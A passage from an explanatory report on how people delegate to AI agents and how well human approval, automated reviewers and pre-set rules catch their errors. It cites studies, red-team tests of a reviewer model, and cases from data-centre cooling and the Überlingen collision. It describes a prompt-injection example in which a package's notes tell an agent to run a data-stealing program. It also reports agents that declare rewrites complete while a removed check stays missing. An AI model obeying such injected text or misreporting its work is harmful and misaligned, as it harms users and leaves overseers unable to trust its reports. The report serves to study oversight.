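Each session received two scores, one for the user's share of the planning decisions and one for their share of the execution decisions. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

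Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, but the number varied with who was making the decisions. It was about eight where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. The number also rose with the user's knowledge of the subject, from about five for novices to about 12 for experts. Much of that gap comes from other differences between the users and their work, however. With the type and value of the task, the month, the occupation and the model held constant, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9%, or roughly 41% in total.

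The split between planning and execution is a useful way to describe delegation, and it fits the finding that users reject many plans and few commands. But the shares are based on the number of decisions, so choosing whether to build a payment system may count no more than choosing its name. The categories also fit purchasing less well than programming. If a manager tells an agent to restock pump seals within eight days and it picks the more expensive supplier, that choice could be classed as planning or execution, and it may affect the company's costs more than any other decision that day.

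A person can also make a planning decision without much control over it. When Claude Code offers three approaches and the user picks one, the classifier could reasonably count the decision as the user's, although the agent chose which three to offer. As with the supplier ranking, the user has formal authority and the agent has some of the real authority. The 70% may therefore overstate how much of the planning people did.

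The study also excludes non-interactive use, in which the agent runs without a person in the conversation. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity. People presumably make a smaller share of the decisions in non-interactive use, so their average across all use would probably be lower than 70%.

### Research inside the AI companies

AI companies have the skills and the motive to delegate more than most, so their own research may be an early sign of what others will do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. A Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026), gives the March figure as 1%. No part of the work was fully autonomous. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research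 work, so the work it led must overlap with the work it did collaboratively.

The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, and relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that AI moves from collaborating to leading by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. If the ratings are right, people have handed over more authority here than in any of the Claude Code studies, where they still did most of the planning. But people may still supervise work that AI leads, and the jump from 1% to 26% in five months is large enough to warrant an independent check.

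Agents take too many actions for people to approve each one by hand. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Agents there attempted more than a billion actions that month, which would take one person over 300 years to review at ten seconds each. Software screened every action first and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

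Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. METR, which tests AI models, has already had unusual access to the company, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives the main public finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't show how much authority people have handed over, because a lab could double its pace while the same people made the same decisions. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence in this area depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

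OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a more familiar division of labour, in which agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. This is the company's own description and it doesn't count decisions, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI delegates less than Anthropic or just reports it differently.

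### Beyond coding

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up at most a few percent. Tasks with many small steps, such as repeated file edits, count more heavily in a sample of calls, so coding's share of all deployments may be smaller.

Agents had considerable autonomy in some of the other uses. Claude rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and Anthropic uses the scores only to compare actions with each other. Agents that sorted customer service requests scored above 6 for autonomy. Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, which looks low for trading, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades actually took place. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored higher for risk (4.4)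 than for autonomy (3.2).

Use of Claude Code is also spreading. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of interactive sessions spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled, from 10% to 20%. The fastest-growing groups of users outside software were in management, sales and law.

Products from other companies often allow more autonomy than people use in Claude Code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rated 30 widely used agents, as they stood at the end of 2025, on the five user roles, from L1 (the user directs everything) to L5 (the user only observes).

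| Type of product | Number | Usual level | When it involves a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | L1–L3 | Coding tools ask before editing files or running commands |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4–L5 | Most ask only before risky steps such as logging in or paying |
| Business workflow platforms | 13 | L1–L2 while a customer designs the agent, often L3–L5 once it runs | The customer sets the rules |

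On six of the business platforms, a new email or a change in a database can start an agent, which then completes the task without human involvement. On HubSpot's platform, for example, actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. The warehouse agent that orders overnight would probably run on a platform like these.

Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents, demos and correspondence with developers, so the index shows what products permit, not how customers set them up. A company could buy an L5 platform and leave every approval step switched on. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from the code that runs it, which wouldn't require usage data, but 23 of the 30 products in the index are fully closed source.

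Surveys of companies cover more of the economy, but their questions are vaguer. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. A firm would count even if it had run only one trial that involved no real orders. McKinsey also estimates that agents could automate $2.9 trillion of economic value in the US by 2030, but this is a forecast based on which work looks automatable and doesn't measure what anyone has delegated. A more relevant survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues (2025), which Anthropic cites, found that the agents companies had put into use tended to be simple and supervised by people.

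An early comparison of ordinary chats, from February 2025, found that Claude performed tasks directly in 43% of uses and collaborated with the user in 57% (Axios, *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025). Anthropic later let three outside groups design their own studies of its data, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A Stanford team found that over half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Such tasks were especially common when people wanted legal or financial guidance. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction, and people usually adapted Claude's output before using it.

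The Stanford team chose its own questions, which makes this study more independent than Anthropic's. But Claude still classified the conversations, and the researchers never saw them. The finding about consequential work also needs careful interpretation, because someone who asks a chatbot whether to sign a lease has delegated some of the thinking but still has to sign it themselves.

### Could models handle more autonomy?

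Anthropic concludes from its February data that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It compares the longest turns in Claude Code, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. METR has since found that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, can work for "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

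Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable. METR's five hours is the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes is the time the agent ran, and an agent may do five hours of human work in much less than 42 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.5 also refers to tasks on which it succeeds half the time, in tests where mistakes have no real consequences. If half of an agent's orders for seals were wrong and each wrong one cost $2,000, a reviewer who caught half the errors would save $500 per order on average, so that agent should not buy seals unattended.

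Anthropic also argues that better models cannot be the whole explanation, because turn length rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. That is fair, but people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so better models could also produce a smooth rise.

The best evidence for an overhang comes from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models and the product improved over the same months, so this doesn't show that the August version would have done as well with less help.

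OpenAI's figures for longer tasks point the other way. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the six months before OpenAI's September update, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. OpenAI's researchers know these agents as well as anyone, so inexperience or excessive caution is unlikely to explain all of the interventions, though some may have been unnecessary.

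An overhang is therefore most plausible for small actions that are easy to undo, where people approve nearly everything already. The evidence is much weaker for tasks of several hours. It is weaker still outside software, because a programmer can test whether code works, while checking a legal or financial judgement may take as much expertise as making it. A direct test would randomly assign similar users to different levels of autonomy, give them the same kinds of task, and count the errors that remain, including those that nobody notices until weeks later.

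## Do people who approve an agent's actions catch its mistakes?

People who approve an agent's actions mostly don't catch its mistakes when the requests come one after another and nearly all of them are harmless. In the largest test of this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt (the request an agent shows its user before it runs an action) displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

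Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

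People also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of it may be because the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

In the earlier example, the warehouse manager had to catch at least 15% of the errors in pump seal orders for a $3 review to pay for itself. Before the cost of the review, catching 17% saves $3.40 per order, and catching 5% saves $1. If she clicks "approve" without reading, she spends much less than $3 of her time, so the company may not lose much money on her, but it shouldn't count her approval as a safeguard.

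### Doubts about the test

The testers had less reason to be careful than real users do, because they worked in an environment built for the study and a deleted database would not have been their own. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't separate good reviewers from bad ones. The average is still reliable, because with over a thousand people, chance alone would move it by only about two percentage points either way.

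A more serious concern is that Anthropic sells auto mode, the product that did well. Auto mode is designed to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and a "clearly dangerous" command is likely to be one of these. People might be better at noticing that a harmless-looking command is wrong for a project they know. The experiment also planted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the 89% does not reflect how often auto mode blocks something harmless.

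The human result in Anthropic's experiment differs from the result of Hossain and colleagues' test of approval screens, in which people who saw only a short description refused 45% of unsafe actions. The rarity of bad requests probably explains a good part of this gap. Half of the actions in Hossain and colleagues' test were unsafe, while Anthropic's experiment had a single, unexpected dangerous command, as would usually be the case at work. The tasks and screens also differed, so we can't be sure that rarity explains the whole gap.

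The day after Anthropic published the results, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepted the main point, that a constant stream of approval requests is "clearly not going to result in safe behavior". He pointed out that auto mode would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

Willison distinguishes accidents, such as deleting the wrong files, from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. He worries more about prompt injection. For example, the notes that come with a software package might tell the agent to run a helper program before testing the code, and that program then steals the user's data. He can't see how any version of auto mode would stop this, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. A person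 approving the command would have the same difficulty, because the command looks routine.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use of Claude Code. Its researchers took sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 is something like deleting rows from a database that customers rely on. It separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action, to distinguish accidents from actions the user requested.

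Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment, these sessions were real work with consequences, but nobody assigned users to a mode. People who approve by hand may do so because they work on systems where mistakes are severe. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they would mislead if the safety system flagged manual and auto mode sessions at different rates. For example, if it flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 0.63 seriously harmful sessions per 1,000 with manual approval and 0.72 with auto mode, and manual approval would look slightly safer. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the experiment,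 though both favour auto mode.

### Why people say yes

Approval fatigue grows with the number of requests, but automation bias and anchoring can lead a person to approve a bad action even if it is the only request of the day. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or opinion one hears. Fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but they don't make a person less inclined to trust the system, and the agent still gives its suggestion first.

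Expertise does not reliably protect people's judgement from the influence of a computer tool or a suggested number. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which 50 professional readers of mammograms examined cases with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the tool. In another experiment, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed prices swayed them as much as the students. The students admitted this, while most of the agents denied it and credited their own judgement.

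AI agents add their own difficulties. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person who approves an agent's actions is usually also the person who wants the job finished. She has to follow a long stream of plans, tool calls and results, which the agent produces faster than she can read, and judge each step as a specialist would. They think long use of such systems also wears down the skills that checking requires, and they sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of their evidence comes from older automation and chatbots, so it makes the danger plausible for agents but doesn't measure it.

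### Errors that give no sign

People can see a dangerous command in the approval request, but many of an agent's mistakes are in finished work that looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people find these mistakes. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they noticed their own carelessness only when something went wrong, and one recalled that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it".

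The researchers then had 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had an error that made an automatic test fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, which broke a stated requirement but did not make the test fail. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that passing the test did not guarantee correct code.

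One task was to add up a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance.

People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result (39%). Among the misses with a confidence rating, people rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so confidence was of little use as a warning. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful, because people who caught one silent defect and missed the other tended to report checking more thoroughly for the one they caught.

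Most people did check something, and Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got. The participants saw their results after the first three tasks, which makes up the difference between the two rounds here:

| What the person did about a silent defect | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory test | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
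| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 10 | 18 |

The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 cases people did something generic, such as rerunning an old example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five more, they had evidence of the defect on their screen but didn't understand what it meant. If an approval log recorded only whether the person had run a test, nearly every review would look diligent.

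The success rate rose from 28% to 51% in the second round, although participants checked about as often as before. They chose better what to check and interpreted the results better. They may have learned where to look from seeing their earlier failures, or from practicing on three tasks. Some also said that the first results made them suspect a trap, a warning they wouldn't get in ordinary work.

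People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Part of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, but people who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which is consistent with careful reading. A manager would learn little about whether staff were reviewing an agent's work by counting their clicks.

The study is small, and its tasks were much shorter than the ones companies give agents in late 2026. The rate at which people fixed a defect ranged from 8% for the hardest task to 75% for the billing task, so the 39% reflects these particular defects. The finding about confidence seems more likely to apply elsewhere, because it doesn't depend on any one success rate.

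### When there is no mistake to catch

Some of an agent's choices have more than one defensible answer. The warehouse agent, for example, could reasonably choose either the cheap supplier or the fast one. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert working with an agent still makes the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had.

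Each participant was the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative and worked with Claude Code. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for farms and had to decide whether to offer it to every farm or to end it. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), its board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. On the way to a recommendation, the analyst had to make four choices:

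- whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost
- which of two statistical methods to use for comparing farms
- whether to assess all member farms or only those that had enrolled
- whether to weight farms by production or count them equally

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, not to alter the data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option. The participants didn't know this.

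Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent backed, so 50% would mean that it had no influence. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that when the agent disagreed with people who had already taken a side, they switched in 60% of cases, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. According to IT之家, neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence.

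The agent's preference had a weaker effect on the final recommendation, shifting it by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the agent had no direct influence, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With one recommendation from each of 50 people, the trial was too small to rule out either no effect or a large one.

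But the agent could still influence the recommendation indirectly, because the choice of measure and method affects the estimated benefit, and the board had set a threshold for that benefit. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the coin flips for the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. They describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, a person who reviews only the final decision may be approving one that the earlier steps have largely settled.

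The participants' own accounts gave little sign of this. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. This closely resembles the case of the estate agents who denied that the listed price had swayed them.

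Anchoring is probably part of the explanation. In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position, and many participants probably had no view of their own yet. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick quotes the researchers as saying that the agent influenced people by "making the case for only one option".

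Following the agent may have been reasonable, since both options were defensible, the participants were new to farming, and the agent's arguments were honest. The agent may also have improved the work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses that people did with it and in 55% of those done without it. The median time also fell from 90 to 65 minutes. The 86% therefore means that a signature on such a report is poor evidence that the expert weighed the options independently, not that experts accepted bad work. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the experts kept the formal authority while the agent had much of the real authority.

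Real agents don't usually have secret instructions to argue for one side, so people at work probably face less pressure from agents than the trial's participants did. The trial also used a single task with invented data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But agents favor some options even without being told to. When the researchers ran the agent with no assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91% of the runs, out of 32 possible combinations.

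This uniformity matters most when many people use the same model. If fifty warehouse managers each ask the same agent whether to favour price or speed, and each goes along with its answer, they will seem to have reached the same view independently. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that such false agreement could weaken the review of AI safety research, which depends on people checking each other's work.

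### Alternatives to approving every step

Few people still defend approval of every step as the main safeguard for a busy agent. The disagreement is over what should replace it.

In Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual actions, so reviewing plans looks promising. But users may reject a plan without having found a mistake, because they have thought of something better or because rejecting it is the easiest way to add a detail. A fair test would plant errors in plans and count how many of them people find, as the 1,053-tester experiment did with commands.

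Reviewing an agent's plan can also miss mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If the manager approves a plan to buy 600 seals and the agent orders 6,000, her careful review didn't prevent the mistake. And a plan that presents one supplier with good arguments anchors her as the agent anchored the analysts.

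A plan could instead show the user that there is a choice to make. Turner suggests standing instructions that make the agent state each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The trial's researchers propose that agents give the best argument for both options, or ask for the user's view first. KIberblick recommends that users write down which way they lean before they prompt the agent, so that the first anchor is their own. These ideas are sensible given the results, but the trial didn't test them. Some users would also tire of hearing both sides of every minor choice, so the agent would have to do this only for choices that affect the outcome.

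The evidence for fewer, better checks is more direct. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, giving people the full facts, organised by consequence, cut their approvals of unsafe actions by more than half. The second round of *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that aiming checks better matters more than adding more of them. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, scheduling checks well saved users time, but the experiment measured speed and did not show that people would notice a rare, silent error.

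Mitchell and colleagues propose adding pauses that make people think at important moments and rotating reviewers before they tire. Anthropic's results suggest a limit to rotation. Even if tiredness explains the whole drop from 17% to 5%, replacing each reviewer in time would only keep the rate near 17%.

A company also can't count on mistakes to keep people alert. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at most, but it suggests that one alarming incident would not keep a manager careful for the rest of the day. A company could plant fake bad orders from time to time to keep reviewers expecting errors and to measure how many they catch. Without such a test, it has no good way to know whether a reviewer who reports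 no errors is actually checking.

Review by a second model has the strongest evidence of stopping dangerous actions. Besides the result with the 1,053 commands, Anthropic reports a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built synthetic attacks on the reviewer. Auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo's retest included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which makes it less likely that Anthropic had only fixed the weaknesses it already knew about.

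In another test that Anthropic commissioned, this one from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with auto mode on. This is weak evidence that the reviewer helped, because only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks switched off entirely, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attempts. Against OpenAI's Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with its own automated reviewer, compared with 19.03% with full access and no reviewer, so that reviewer appears to have made a large difference.

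A model that blocks dangerous commands may be no better than people at noticing what is missing from finished work. In assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, a small group's study of its own software, researchers silently removed one check from rewritten code, then gave AI agents the code and a log of the session that had supposedly produced it. When the code had only been moved and the log showed the old and new versions side by side, the agents restored the missing check in 36 of 36 sessions. On a rewrite of 2,782 lines, they restored it in 8 of 74 sessions, across 12 models, and often declared the work complete without restoring it. The study doesn't establish why the large rewrite was harder, but as in the human results, a review could look finished without addressing the part that was wrong.

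The same limit would apply in the warehouse. An automated reviewer might block an order that exceeds the manager's instructions, but ordering the wrong type of seal at a normal price from an approved supplier isn't one of the dangers it checks for. To catch that mistake, someone has to compare the part number with what the customer needs.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but in one test 86% of people approved a dangerous command. The recommendation makes sense only if these reviews are rare enough for reviewers to prepare for them, and if reviewers can see the exact change and have time to refuse it. Someone who has already approved 59 prompts that morning will probably approve the next one the same way, even if it is high-stakes.

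Letting experienced users interrupt the agent is the least tested alternative. Anthropic's earlier data showed that they approve less and interrupt more than new users, but those figures don't include mistakes that nobody noticed. *Looks Fine to Me* found that people with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects, which suggests that practice with agents may not be enough. Programming skill did help, with success rates of 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

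For a purchasing manager, this would mean that knowing pumps matters more than knowing the software, and that interruption works least well on mistakes that look routine. She can stop an agent that is visibly stuck or ordering from an unfamiliar supplier, but an order for the wrong seal looks like any other until a customer tries to fit the seal.

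## What changes when decisions must be made in real time?

A person can approve an agent's action only if there is enough time to notice the request, understand it and respond. When there isn't, people must instead set rules beforehand (pre-authorisation), keep a short period in which they can cancel an action (a veto window), or stop the software once something has gone wrong.

| Arrangement | What the person decides | What happens if nobody responds |
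|---|---|---|
| Approval | Whether each action goes ahead | The action waits |
| Rules set beforehand | Which actions the software may take, and within what limits | The software acts within the limits |
| Veto window | Whether to cancel an action before a deadline | The action goes ahead |
| Emergency stop | When to halt the software | The software keeps acting |

Only approval makes the software wait for a person. Under the other arrangements a distracted supervisor has the same effect as one who agrees.

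### Forty agents and four reviewers

Time can also run out when no single decision is urgent. Suppose a wholesaler runs 40 agents, and each takes one consequential action every five minutes, such as placing an order or changing a price. Together they take 480 such actions an hour. If each review takes 30 seconds, an hour of the agents' work needs 240 minutes of reviewing, so four people must review without pause:

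40 agents × 12 actions per hour × 0.5 minutes ÷ 60 minutes = 4 reviewers

Thirty seconds is not generous. People typically needed slightly longer with the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

Four reviewers is also a minimum, because reviewers need breaks and requests arrive unevenly. If each person reviews for 45 minutes of every hour, the company needs six people on duty. Keeping six on duty day and night takes about 25 full-time employees, before accounting for holidays and sick leave. A reviewer who works without pause reaches the fiftieth request after 25 minutes, when approval fatigue may already have set in.

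A veto window doesn't reduce this work. Suppose one person watches all 40 agents and has a minute to cancel each action. Eight actions arrive every minute and she can read two, so six go ahead unread. Extending the window to an hour would not help, because she would still fall behind by six actions a minute. A veto window also hides the shortage of reviewers because unread actions go ahead, whereas under an approval rule they would pile up where her boss could see them.

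Long veto windows work better when people are likely to notice a mistake without routine review. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is useful because a customer whose database vanishes will notice, so nobody has to inspect every deletion in advance.

Pre-authorisation reduces the number of actions a person must review. If there are 480 actions an hour and rules let 19 out of 20 through, one person could spend two and a half minutes on each of the remaining 24. But it is difficult to write rules that select the right 24. For example, a rule that sends large orders to a person will miss a series of small orders for the wrong part.

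The damage agents do before an emergency stop depends on how long people take to use it. If all 40 agents read the same faulty price list, and staff need ten minutes to notice and two more to stop them, the agents will take 96 bad actions in that time. Faster software would do far more damage in the same twelve minutes.

### Cooling a data centre

Google's data centres took about two years to move from having people approve each cooling recommendation to using rules set beforehand. In the first stage, neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. DeepMind, Google's AI company, reported in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016) that the system had consistently cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in tests at a live data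 centre.

The effect on the whole building was smaller. Engineers measure a data centre's efficiency by dividing its total energy use by the energy its computers use. DeepMind reported a 15% reduction in overhead, which is all the energy used beyond what the computers themselves use. In a building with a ratio of 1.20, this would lower the ratio to 1.17 and save 2.5% of the total electricity.

The operators prompted the move to automatic control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that they found carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. The obstacle was having to do this repeatedly, day and night, rather than reaction time, since cooling plants change slowly enough for a person to approve a new setting.

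Since 2018, or shortly before, the software has settled each adjustment itself in several data centres. Every five minutes it goes through the same steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the cooling system from the sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. The software drops combinations it has low confidence in and those that would break the operators' safety limits, and picks the most efficient of the rest.
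4. The data centre's own control system checks the choice against a separate set of limits, then carries it out.

The operators no longer choose individual settings, but they still set the limits within which the AI works. They can leave AI control at any time, which returns the plant to the rules that ran it before. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, and does so gradually to avoid jolting the equipment. The old rules are an unusually good fallback because, although less efficient, they are known to work.

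Gamble and Gao report average savings of about 30% under direct control, up from 12% at launch nine months earlier. The gap between this and the earlier 40% doesn't show how much of the savings was lost by removing the operators, because Google had also confined the software to a narrower range of settings. Google also measured the 30% against the plants' past performance, so other changes at the sites could have affected the figure.

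A later test gives a fairer comparison. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports on a similar method used at a university and at a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. The researchers alternated daily between the AI and the existing controller from Trane, a building-equipment company, so that both faced similar weather. The AI used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. These savings are much smaller than Google's, but the buildings and the basis for comparison were different.

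The experiment also shows a weakness of rules set beforehand. Luo and colleagues could guarantee limits on the AI's actions, such as the lowest temperature it could request from a chiller, but not on the results, such as later sensor temperatures, because enforcing those limits depended on the AI's own predictions. The software discarded any action that it predicted would break one of 24 limits on results, and engineers made manual adjustments when that was not enough. The building's control system could also alter an unsafe action or take back control under its normal rules.

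These results have not made direct control routine everywhere. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the 2022 tests as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) sorted 28 studies of control methods and found that 18 had tested only in simulation, while five had reached physical equipment or a working facility. One person sorted the studies from their abstracts, so the exact split is uncertain. None of the 28 counted water use, which matters because a controller set to minimise electricity is not rewarded for saving water. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) adds that developers often don't have a well-trained model ready by the time a site can use it, and still have to win operators' trust.

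### Two instructions over Überlingen

An aircraft's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will be at its closest. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, at high altitude TCAS warns the pilots 48 seconds before that point and gives an instruction to climb or descend at 35 seconds. The two aircraft's systems coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. The pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds, without asking an air traffic controller, and report it when they have time.

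TCAS reverses the usual arrangement for an AI agent. The software decides and a person carries out the decision, with no time to check the reasoning. But the software's authority covers only vertical movement during the last seconds before a possible collision.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The flight recorders and radio recordings give the sequence:

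| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller is busy with another aircraft |
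| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. In the Tupolev's cockpit, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's pilot followed TCAS's instruction to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, records that he switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the instruction and reached the required rate of descent 12 seconds later.

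Both crews followed their training, so it would be too simple to blame the commander for distrusting a machine. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an addition, while the Boeing's operator taught its pilots to put TCAS first. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller had priority.

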